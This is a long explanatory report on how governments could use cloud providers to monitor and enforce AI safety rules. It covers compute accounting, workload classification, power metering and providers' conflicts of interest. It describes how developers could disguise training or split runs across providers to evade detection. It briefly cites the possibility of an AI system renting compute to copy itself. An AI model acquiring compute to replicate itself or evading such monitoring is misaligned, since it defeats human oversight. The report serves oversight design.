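# Cloud providers and AI safety rules: their regulatory leverage and their commercial conflicts of interest

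## Why would a government use cloud providers to enforce AI safety rules?

Cloud providers rent out computing power in their data centres. The largest, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are known as hyperscalers. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable AI models (frontier developers), get almost all of their computing power from hyperscalers and other cloud providers, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. A government that wants to check whether such a developer obeys a safety rule, or to stop it when it doesn't, could therefore work through the provider as well as dealing with the developer directly. But cloud providers have a conflict of interest, because they make money when their customers use more AI, and some also own shares in AI developers or build their own models.

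### Compute, training and inference

In AI policy, "compute" means the processing power that developers use to train and run models. It is measured in arithmetic operations, each a single addition or multiplication. If 20,000 AI chips (processors specialised for this kind of arithmetic) can each do 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of that capacity for 90 days, they perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in total.

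Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, the developer runs a very large body of data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model for users. A frontier training run takes thousands or tens of thousands of chips working together. A single copy of the finished model needs far fewer, perhaps a few dozen, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). But a popular service runs many copies at once, and the paper concludes that most of the world's AI compute goes to inference. It cites AWS's own estimate, already several years old, that inference made up 90% of its workload.

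The split can look quite different inside a frontier developer. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and at most 27% of that went on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which draws on the prospectus Anthropic published before its stock-market listing. The rest includes training, but also inference for free users and for Anthropic's own use of its Claude models. So a rule that delays training would affect the larger part of Anthropic's compute bill, while limits on inference would affect the part that brings in its revenue.

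Developers usually rent compute as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies machines, storage and networking, and the customer installs and runs its own software on them. With a hosted model, the provider runs a developer's finished model and sells access to it through its own platform. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power and also resell Claude, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) described. They also compete with Anthropic. A rule that covers IaaS can easily miss hosted models, which would be a large gap. Mint's *Explained*, another account of the prospectus, reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through its relationships with the three big cloud providers.

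### Who sells computing power to whom

Companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to the market-research firm Synergy. Synergy's figures, reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), put AWS at 26% of the market, Microsoft at 19% and Google at 16%. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX (which bought the AI developer xAI earlier in the year) had 3%, and CoreWeave, a newer, fast-growing provider, had 2%. The top three together held 61%, down from 62% a year before. AWS lost three points but Google gained three, so newcomers have so far taken little of the group's combined share.

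These shares cover all cloud services, including ordinary websites and databases. AI-specific services make up only about a third of the total, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Ownership of AI chips better indicates who could act as a checkpoint. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

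Most of that hardware isn't used for frontier work by outside developers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers combined, including the labs inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half. A regulator that started with the chips would still have to identify the few customers doing frontier work among many others.

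Those few customers have signed very large contracts. Anthropic's are for committed spend, a binding promise to pay for a set amount of service whether or not the customer uses it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum Anthropic owes each of the three big providers, due as they deliver the capacity. *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (UA.News, 2026) adds its agreements with SpaceX. The best available list for OpenAI is in *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), from a German stock-market site. Many of the amounts in that list are maximums, so the two companies' figures in the table aren't directly comparable.

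| Developer | Main sources of compute | Reported size of the contracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave | $300bn, $250bn, $138bn and $22bn, many of them upper limits |
| Anthropic | Google, Amazon, Microsoft | At least $121.3bn, $110.0bn and $44.9bn |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn through 2029 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's own chips | Self-supplied |
| Meta's AI labs | Mostly Meta's own chips | Self-supplied, with some rented capacity |

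The last two rows are Epoch AI's presumption, since neither company publishes how it divides its chips. They show the limit of any scheme that relies on cloud providers, because a developer that supplies its own compute has no outside provider through which the government could enforce its rules.

Anthropic is also moving partway towards self-supply. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, outside partners provide the building and power and run the site day to day, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. UA.News reported that the aim is to depend less on suppliers that compete with Anthropic. It is unclear whether a law about "cloud providers" would cover those partners.

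### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. Sastry and colleagues, from universities, think tanks and OpenAI, argue that compute is the easiest of these inputs for a government to regulate because of four properties.

Compute is easier to detect than a training method or a dataset, which can fit on a hard drive. A large training cluster occupies an industrial building, draws as much power as tens of thousands of American homes, and needs permits and a grid connection before it can open.

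Computing power is also excludable: whoever holds the chips can keep other people off them, if only by unplugging a network cable. And while one customer is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. Published data and algorithms have neither property. Anyone who has downloaded a paper can easily copy it, even after the original is taken down. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

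Compute can also be measured in units, unlike the talent of a research team. A regulator can count chips, look up their speed and set a threshold for the number of operations.

Finally, a few firms supply most of the computing power used for AI. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the most common AI chips. The 2026 cloud market shares suggest that cloud computing is also fairly concentrated, though much less so than chipmaking.

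Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, and data and algorithms "low" or "medium" on every one. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, so I would put more weight on the physical argument behind them, which is that chips, unlike information, are scarce objects in known places.

Sastry and colleagues list several limits to this argument. It holds for large models, and only as long as building them takes a great deal of hardware. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, some narrow models may be dangerous even if they need little compute, and training spread across many sites would be harder to spot. A finished model is also a file, so someone who steals or downloads the weights can run a copy on relatively few chips. Sastry and colleagues therefore think that rules on deployment alone would not protect against the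 most severe risks.

A government that finds a data centre still doesn't know what is running inside it. To learn that, it needs the owner to monitor how customers use the machines and report that use. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the owner is usually a cloud provider.

### The provider as a regulatory intermediary

A regulatory intermediary is a private firm that the state uses to check or enforce rules on others. For example, international standards against money laundering require banks to verify their customers' identities, keep records and act to prevent illicit flows of money. If a payment looks suspicious, the bank can hold it and ask the customer to explain. The state gives banks this job because they already process the payments.

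*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes giving cloud providers much the same role as banks. Regulators often depend on what AI developers report about themselves, and developers have growing reasons to slant those reports. A provider gives regulators a second source of information. It typically serves several developers, and it can screen customers by how much compute they use, so that small ones avoid the paperwork. There are also far fewer providers capable of frontier work than there are banks.

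Heim and colleagues describe four roles for cloud providers. The least controversial is securing systems, since customers want it anyway. A thief who copies a model's weights has the model, so providers guard their buildings, update firmware and defend their networks. Heim and colleagues think today's measures are probably good enough against opportunistic attackers, if the customer does its part, but not against persistent, well-funded experts.

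Record keeping means storing information such as how much compute each customer used. If an AI system malfunctions and causes a financial loss, investigators could use the records to trace who developed and deployed it. Providers already collect much of this data to bill customers.

Verification takes more work, because the provider checks what a customer has declared. Suppose a law requires developers to report any training run above a certain number of operations, and a customer says it used its cluster to train several small models, each below the threshold. The provider would compare that account with the usage data and flag a mismatch. Researchers have only partly established how well a provider could do this without reading the customer's code.

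Enforcement means limiting or cutting off compute. A provider could refuse to supply a run above the threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Heim and colleagues keep this role separate from verification, and I think rightly so in practice:

 an order to cut off a customer may rest on police intelligence that the provider has never seen, and a violation that the provider does find may call for a fine instead of a shutdown.

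Heim and colleagues present this as a conceptual model that is not ready to implement. A developer could evade it by splitting its work among several providers, so the providers would need common reporting standards. A developer could also use its own data centres. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover internal use as well, so that a large technology company couldn't escape them by saying it has no customer. But the company would then be checking itself, and the government would be back to relying on self-reporting.

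### Three meanings of leverage

"Leverage" can mean three things in this setting, and a policy that increases one may increase or reduce another.

Heim and colleagues want the state to gain leverage over developers through their cloud providers. That leverage depends on the developer having no other source of computing power. Based on the end-2025 figures, it would be considerable over OpenAI and Anthropic but slight over Google, which would have to enforce the rule against itself. It is also weaker when a developer buys from several providers. Anthropic has written software that distributes its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so a rule that bound only one provider might just move the work to another, though not quickly while capacity is short.

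A cloud provider has leverage over its customers with or without a safety law. It writes the acceptable use policy (the contract terms on what customers may not do) and decides who gets scarce capacity. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) relayed reports, based on a leaked draft of the prospectus, that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from AWS, Google and Microsoft as they came to see it as a competitor. These reports are second-hand, and a general chip shortage could explain much of the difficulty. Long contracts add to the provider's leverage. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion through April 2036, and Mint reported that Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the agreement. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers,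 by contrast, can leave at any time.

Providers have leverage over a government that needs their help. A regulator that relies on a provider both for information and to cut off developers' computing can't do much without that provider's cooperation. Governments are also cloud customers, and some keep classified data with commercial providers. Providers can also warn that strict oversight will drive AI work to countries with looser rules or cost American cloud companies business abroad. Heim and colleagues, who favour oversight, take both possibilities seriously, so a regulator couldn't dismiss these warnings as merely self-serving. Each new duty a government gives providers extends its reach over developers but also makes it more dependent on the providers.

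### The conflict of interest

Cloud providers make money from the AI use they would have to restrict. They charge customers to use their chips and take a cut of sales when they resell hosted models. Blocking a training run or suspending a customer can lose a provider income, unless another customer takes the capacity or a contract makes the first one pay anyway. Banks face a similar problem when a lucrative client turns out to be laundering money, but a cloud provider may depend far more on a single customer. OpenAI could account for about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion order backlog, according to *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz*.

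## What can a cloud provider see, and what can it stop?

A cloud provider can't enforce a safety rule against a customer unless it can tell what the customer is doing. Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small providers and held six interviews with commercial providers. They concluded that providers already collect most of the data they would need to estimate how much compute a customer uses, and probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference. But a provider can't normally find out which model the customer is training or what data goes into it.

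### What the provider already knows

The provider's information comes in layers, from the account details down to the customer's own files.

| Layer | Examples | What it can show | How a customer could distort it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity and billing | Names, addresses, payment details, IP addresses | Who the customer is | Give false details |
| Hardware allocation | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Very difficult with a single provider |
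| Network traffic | Volume and timing of data between machines, and in and out of the cluster | Which machines are working on the same job | Change how the job communicates, probably losing speed |
| Chip counters and power draw | How busy each chip and its memory are, electricity use | What kind of job it is, and roughly how large | Change how the job runs, probably losing speed |
| Code and data | Software, training data, model weights | What the job actually does | The provider doesn't normally look |

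Providers' weakest information is about who their customers are, but few customers rent enough hardware for frontier training, so a provider could examine each of them closely. Heim and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which sometimes commission intelligence reports on high-risk clients and trace who ultimately controls them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, raise the possibility that the customer might be an AI system trying to acquire computing power, for instance to copy itself. They want providers to check that a legitimate legal entity is behind the account.

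Allocation records are much more reliable. A customer can use only the chips the provider assigns to it, and the provider logs the hours of use for billing. If a customer asks for tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a fast network, it is probably planning a large training run, and the provider knows this before the run begins.

A provider can learn a lot from network traffic without reading its contents. During a training run, the machines exchange data with each other in a regular pattern and have little contact with the internet, while a service that answers users' questions constantly exchanges data with its users.

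Some providers also collect readings from the chips to find faults and tune performance. These readings don't contain the customer's files, but Heim and colleagues warn that some of them could expose details of those files. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) lists attacks in which researchers used the side effects of a computation to recover a neural network's design and weights, or users' text. Detailed readings that a provider stored for a regulator would therefore also be a target for thieves.

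A provider could answer most questions about what a customer is doing by looking at its code and data. But providers' terms generally bar their staff from looking unless the customer agrees, the cluster needs repair or the law requires it, and the customer may also have encrypted its files.

### Counting operations

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer or a job has used. The simplest method needs only billing data. Providers charge by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim point out that they can convert chip-hours into operations:

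operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves. It is always below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data.

Take a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above that size, until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Suppose a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips, which have a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 34% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip performs

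10^15 × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.64 × 10^21 operations.

Dividing 10^26 by that figure gives about 38,000 chips.

Heim and colleagues estimate around 60,000 chips, for the same chip, 90 days and 34% utilisation. If 60,000 chips take 90 days to reach 10^26 operations, each performs about 2.14 × 10^14 a second. At 34% utilisation, that implies a peak speed of 6.3 × 10^14, well below the H100's. Heim and colleagues don't give the peak speed they used, but it may have come from an older chip. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists a peak of 6.24 × 10^14 for Nvidia's A100 when it works with 8-bit whole numbers, and putting that into the formula gives about 60,600 chips. This is only a guess, and the H100's peak speed with a utilisation of 21% would produce the same gap.

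Peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. According to the same list, an A100 can do 19.5 trillion operations a second with 32-bit numbers, 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit ones. A rule that counts operations without naming a format would let each provider choose one, and a provider that would rather not report a customer could choose the slowest to get a lower count.

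Even a rough count can rule customers out. At the speed assumed above, reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 12,900 H100s at 100% utilisation, which nobody achieves. A provider could safely ignore anyone renting fewer than that for the same period, unless the customer used a faster number format. For the remaining customers, billing data gives only an upper limit on the computation used to train any one model. A customer with 38,000 chips may have trained one large model or ten small ones, or spent the whole 90 days serving users.

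The provider can get a closer estimate by measuring what the chips did. Counters on the chip record how many instructions it has executed, and the flow of data to and from its memory gives a second estimate. Heim and colleagues call this the empirical compute budget. It doesn't show what the operations were for, so the provider also has to work out what kind of job the customer is running.

### Telling training from inference

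Workload classification means inferring the kind of job from technical data, without reading the code. This works because training and inference use chips differently. In a training step, the chips run data forward through the network, work backwards to find how each weight should change, then update the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. In a large training run, the chips go through these phases together, so their power draw rises and falls together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites earlier measurements from cloud data centres, in which training left only about 3% of the power capacity to spare, compared with about 21% for inference, because the training chips peaked at the same moment.

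Heim and colleagues sketch how a provider could classify customers' computing jobs. It would first list the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost. It would then run or simulate known jobs on each one, record the technical data, and use these examples to set cut-offs or train a classifier, a program that sorts new jobs into categories. When a customer rented one of these configurations, the provider would verify the customer's identity, ask what the hardware was for and run the classifier to check the answer. Staff would follow up if the result was unclear.

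In 2024 there was little evidence that cloud providers could reliably tell what kind of AI job a customer was running. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that sorted jobs by model design with 95% accuracy on a public dataset of over 3,000 AI jobs. But researchers had mostly run such jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to disguise them. Heim and colleagues also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

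### Tests with disguised training

The 2026 experiments are a better guide, because the researchers also acted as a cheating customer would. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip and took nine readings from each chip every second, including its power draw, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, flagging 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work.

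They then spent five rounds trying to evade the classifier, for instance by slowing training down, mixing it with inference or making it look like another kind of computation. After each round they retrained the classifier on the new tricks. To test it on unfamiliar tricks, they left each family of disguises out of the training data in turn. The classifier was right 92.2% of the time on average. It did worst against cheats who had examined the inner workings of an earlier version, detecting only 43% to 87% of their training. Disguised training spread over several chips was easier to detect, at 99.6% or more, because the chips had to exchange data. That is encouraging for frontier runs, though the largest machines tested had eight chips.

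Even a 3% false-alarm rate produces many wrong flags when a provider screens many customers. Suppose it screens 1,000 large jobs, 10 of which are training. At these error rates, it would flag all or nearly all of the training runs and about 30 innocent jobs, so about three in four flags would be wrong. The provider can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before it flags a job, but it would then miss more training runs. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer a sensitive setting and a provider to prefer a lenient one that doesn't bother legitimate customers. If the provider chooses the setting, it can weaken the rule for commercial reasons without falsifying any records.

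The readings also have to be genuine. A customer who rents machines can't normally tamper with the provider's monitoring, but the operator of the machines can. Rahman and Tajdari say that checking an operator would require counters it can't alter, a signed channel for the readings, and protection for the monitoring software. Kimpson and colleagues write that such protections do not yet exist. Chip readings could therefore help an honest provider check its customers, but they wouldn't help a regulator much if the provider was colluding with a customer or training its own models.

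### Meters outside the provider's control

A regulator that distrusts the provider could install its own meter on the power supply. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Using only the current measurements, their classifier distinguished between training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data.

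They then tested four ways of disguising training as inference. The classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had no examples of that disguise. The fourth updates only a small part of the model and hides those updates among inference. The classifier detected it 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during a weight update raised that rate to at least 98%. All four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, which is a serious deterrent for a run that already costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

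Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of chip but gave his detector no examples of training. It recorded what the operator's declared work (inference and idling) looked like and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not. In a continuous test, it found all 188 bursts of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise over 1,000 false alarms an hour, so a real scheme would have to combine their signals.

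The method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. A verifier who forgets to record one kind of legitimate job will notice the mistake, because the monitor will sound constantly. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording, there may be no warning. In one of Kimpson's tests, mixing a minute and a half of training into about 28 minutes of recordings made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely.

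Installing a meter on every chip would be a large job. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether a single meter for a whole facility would be enough. A large training run alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, and their method looks for that rhythm even as it drifts. With only two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise they found hid training in 73% of the five-minute windows, but over a full day the method still caught 87% of such runs. In small training tests, this type of disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

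These detection figures come from simulated power data, not from a working data centre. The method detects a rhythm in power use rather than training itself, so other machinery or software with a similar cycle can trigger it. A regulator could reasonably use such an alarm to start an inspection, but it would be poor grounds for a shutdown.

Power is also a bad measure of how many operations took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues start from a simple relation:

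power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The meter measures only total energy. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The operator could do its declared work efficiently, let the verifier assume it had been inefficient, and use the energy saved for hidden work. The meter's usefulness therefore depends on how much work the operator could hide this way, as a share of what the machine could do in its declared format.

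Measurements on A100 chips put the worst case for hidden work at 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work. This is a cautious upper bound, but a schedule designed to fool the meter could hide at least 41%. The bound fell to 5.9% only under the strictest conditions considered, in which the verifier could rerun the declared work and observe how the chip was operating. A regulator with a power meter would still need the provider's allocation records to determine how large a run was.

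### What confidential computing hides and could prove

Confidential computing hides a customer's code and data from the cloud provider. The processor runs the customer's software in a hardware-protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the provider's staff and management software can't read. Nvidia's H100 and AMD's and Intel's data-centre processors have this feature, and cloud providers increasingly offer it. The provider still knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, and can measure how much power they use.

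The same hardware can also sign a statement about the software it is running, using a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer can pass this statement to the provider or directly to a regulator as evidence. According to Heim and colleagues, a developer might prove in this way that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, or that it did or didn't train on a certain dataset. The regulator would learn nothing else about the model.

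When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. Work on auditing finished models was more advanced than work on auditing training. One published method for verifying training data still required the developer to show sensitive data to the verifier.

A signed statement about one job doesn't rule out a second job on other machines, and better engineering of the protected area won't fix that by itself. To prove that it did not do something, a developer has to account for all of its compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes FlexHEG, a proposed chip-security design that would support such claims through compute accounting and is still at an early stage.

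Confidential computing appeals to cloud providers because governments can't force them to hand over data they can't read. Heim and colleagues think this could help foreign customers trust American clouds. But providers also can't inspect the data when they suspect a customer of wrongdoing, so more confidentiality means less oversight unless a rule requires customers to produce proofs.

### Stopping a customer

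Providers control their machines both physically and through management software, so they can cut off an account whenever they choose. Heim and colleagues note that providers already do this widely. Egan and Heim see this ability as an advantage over export controls on chips. Once a chip has left the country, the government can't take it back or control what the buyer does with it, but a provider can restrict or end cloud access at any stage.

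Suspending a customer's account is the bluntest measure a cloud provider can take. It can also limit how many chips the customer may rent, withhold new capacity until the developer meets its reporting duties, slow a job while staff investigate, or stop that job and leave the others running. The gentler measures often require better information. A provider can enforce a quota using only its allocation records, but to stop only the offending job, it has to know which one that is.

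Blocking a particular model is harder still. Heim and colleagues say a provider can't currently do this on rented machines without looking at the customer's code or data. Hosted models are an exception, because the provider can withdraw them from its platform.

Wrongly stopping a customer can do a lot of damage, depending on what the chips were doing. If a provider halts a training run by mistake, the developer can usually restart from its last saved copy of the weights. The developer mainly loses time, though one day on 38,000 chips is 912,000 chip-hours. Wrongly cutting off inference hurts people outside the dispute. A hospital or bank whose software relies on the model loses the service at once and may not be able to switch to another model that day. Heim and colleagues warn that an attack on a large AI deployment could shut down dozens of critical services nationwide. A mistaken suspension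 could have the same effect.

Suspending a developer's whole account would interrupt both training and inference. For a suspected breach of a training rule, it makes more sense to freeze the training job and any new capacity while existing users keep their service. A provider can do that only if it knows which machines are doing which job, or if the developer has separated training from inference in advance.

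### Ways around the provider

Suppose a developer splits the 90-day run on 38,000 H100s among three providers, copying the unfinished model from one to the next every 30 days. Each provider counts about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, a third of the 10^26 threshold. This is why Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total. All three would see from the rate that the customer was computing fast enough to reach the threshold in 90 days. To find out whether it did, they would have to share their records, which raises questions of confidentiality and competition law.

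Heim and colleagues argue that a well-placed threshold makes this kind of splitting impractical. Each new generation of models tends to need about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold is just above the compute used for today's largest models, a developer would have to spread the next generation over more than ten providers, and there aren't that many with enough capacity. The argument holds for a run of 10^27 operations under a threshold of 10^26. But a developer only slightly over the threshold could still split the work. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations would need only three providers, and Anthropic already buys from four.

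The patterns that classifiers rely on also change, even when no one is trying to evade a rule, because new model designs and training methods alter how chips communicate and how heavily they are used. Providers would have to keep collecting new examples, and developers would have to tell them something about methods they regard as trade secrets. Reinforcement learning is already hard to classify. The model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer updates the weights according to how well the attempts went. Making the attempts is inference, so much of the run can look like a service answering users.

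A more basic problem is that a developer can improve a model's results after training, by letting it reason longer about each question or by generating many answers and picking the best. Both methods use more inference compute but add nothing to the training total. A model just below the threshold could therefore match one above it on some tasks, and no report would be required.

The provider could count the extra inference as easily as it counts training. But it couldn't tell from the chip-hours on the bill whether the model was working for hours on one hard problem or answering easy questions from millions of people. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules as inference becomes more powerful. As of April 2026, the paper had found no comprehensive framework for governing inference compute.

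## How can an AI safety rule cost a cloud provider money?

A cloud provider that can stop a customer's work may have good financial reasons not to. A safety rule can add to its expenses, reduce its sales or leave it with chips that nobody is paying for. Checking customers' identities should cost a hyperscaler very little, but a long halt to frontier training could threaten hundreds of billions of dollars in expected revenue.

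| Cost to the provider | A kind of rule that could cause it | When the cost is large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance staff and systems | KYC checks and record keeping | The provider is small |
| Weaker confidentiality | A duty to inspect jobs or give usage data to a government | Many customers are foreign or handle secrets |
| Customers who leave | A rule that binds providers in only one country | Customers have short contracts and other suppliers |
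| Delayed or cancelled work | Official approval before training or release | Customers pay only for what they use |
| Idle chips | A long pause or a cap on training | The provider borrowed heavily and has few other customers |
| Liability | A right to sue providers that ignore dangerous use | The harm is severe and the developer can't pay for it |

### Compliance, confidentiality and lost customers

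To follow a KYC rule, a provider has to hire people to vet customers and build systems to store the records. Microsoft and Oracle don't report this expense separately. Suppose compliance takes 200 people at $250,000 a year each, or $50 million a year. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that its cloud revenue had passed $214 billion for the year, so this hypothetical expense would be about 0.02% of that revenue.

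A rule that makes providers inspect jobs or pass usage data to a government could cost them more, because it weakens their promise that customers can control where their AI runs and under whose laws. Microsoft said this control, known as AI sovereignty, was "increasingly top of mind" for its customers. The company had just agreed to offer models from the French developer Mistral on systems that can run fully disconnected from outside networks. Customers who pay for such systems may well object to their provider sending reports to the US government.

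How many would leave is unknown, but Anthropic's experience with its model Claude Fable offers a hint. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's prospectus, lists data-retention issues with Fable among several possible reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter of 2026. The other reasons include unpopular models and a strong competitor, so this is only slight evidence.

A rule that applies in one country gives customers a reason to buy computing power elsewhere, but existing contracts make them slower to leave. If Anthropic moved its work abroad, it would still owe its current suppliers their minimum payments. A provider is therefore more likely to lose new contracts than existing ones.

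Users of AI models can switch much faster. Open models, which anyone can download and run, handled 13% of text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in April 2026 and more than half in August, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* (2026). Price probably explains most of that shift. A cloud provider may lose little when users switch, because it can rent out the same machines to run open models. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said demand was growing whichever model customers chose. If a safety rule drove users from Claude to an open model on Azure, Anthropic would probably lose far more than Microsoft.

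A rule that binds every cloud provider costs each of them less than acting alone would. A provider that introduced strict checks on its own could lose customers to laxer rivals. Anthropic warned investors of a similar problem, saying its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Yeni Şafak reported.

### Delayed work and idle chips

Suppose a regulator must approve large training runs in advance, and its review delays a run on 38,000 H100 chips by two weeks. That is about 12.8 million chip-hours, or $38 million in rent at an assumed price of $3 an hour. If the customer pays only for what it uses, the provider loses that rent, minus what it saves on electricity and anything it earns from other customers during the delay. A customer that has committed to pay regardless bears the cost itself.

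A delay to a model's release can cost the provider other income besides rent. Microsoft keeps everything Azure customers pay for OpenAI's models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* (2026). It also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a cap. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) cites an estimate that this share is 20%, which neither company has confirmed. If a rule kept a new OpenAI model off the market, Microsoft could lose income from both sources.

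A long pause is most dangerous for a provider that has borrowed money to buy its chips. Interest, rent and depreciation continue whether or not the chips are running. Oracle had $125 billion of debt in September 2026, according to Primary Ignition's *Oracle Cloud Revenue Growth Hits 30% as $664B Backlog Mounts* (2026). As of February, it had also committed to $261 billion of additional leases, nearly all for data centres and lasting 15 to 19 years. Oracle expects only about half of its contracted future revenue to arrive within 36 months, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of its September earnings call.

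Oracle is also taking on direct exposure to OpenAI that lenders didn't want. Lenders offered much better terms when Oracle signed the lease for a data centre, according to a report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* (2026). Oracle would still owe the rent under such a lease if OpenAI no longer needed the building.

From June to August 2026, Oracle invested $28 billion, mostly to build capacity, while its operations brought in $23 billion. It has started to shift some of this burden to customers, who either pay in advance or supply their own chips under most of its new AI contracts.

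Microsoft is better protected. It invested $45.2 billion from July to September 2026 and still brought in more cash than it spent, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue* (2026). In July, an analyst asked what Microsoft would do if the industry built too much. Hood answered that the company could slow its chip purchases, stagger construction and use spare capacity for its own products. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, added that "all of us" were reading about 1873, the year a boom in railway building ended in a financial panic.

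Hood's plan would work well if a safety rule reduced demand gradually, since Microsoft could order fewer chips. It would be less useful in a sudden pause, because Microsoft spends about two-thirds of its capital budget on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, and has only a few years after installing it to earn the money back.

### How much of the business depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

A provider's backlog is the value of services that customers have contracted for but the provider has not yet delivered. The backlogs of the major hyperscalers reached $2.34 trillion in mid-2026, almost three times the figure a year earlier. Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?* (2026) published estimates by the investment bank Jefferies of how much of this comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table combines those estimates with the latest available backlog for each provider, so their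 dates don't match exactly.

| Provider | Backlog | Share from OpenAI and Anthropic | Their share of cloud revenue, April to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | $677bn (September 2026) | 30–40% | About 25% of Azure |
| Oracle | $664bn (August 2026) | About 45%, from OpenAI alone | No estimate |
| Google | Over $460bn (March 2026) | About 40% | About 45% |
| Amazon | $364bn (March 2026) | 45–50% | About 6% |

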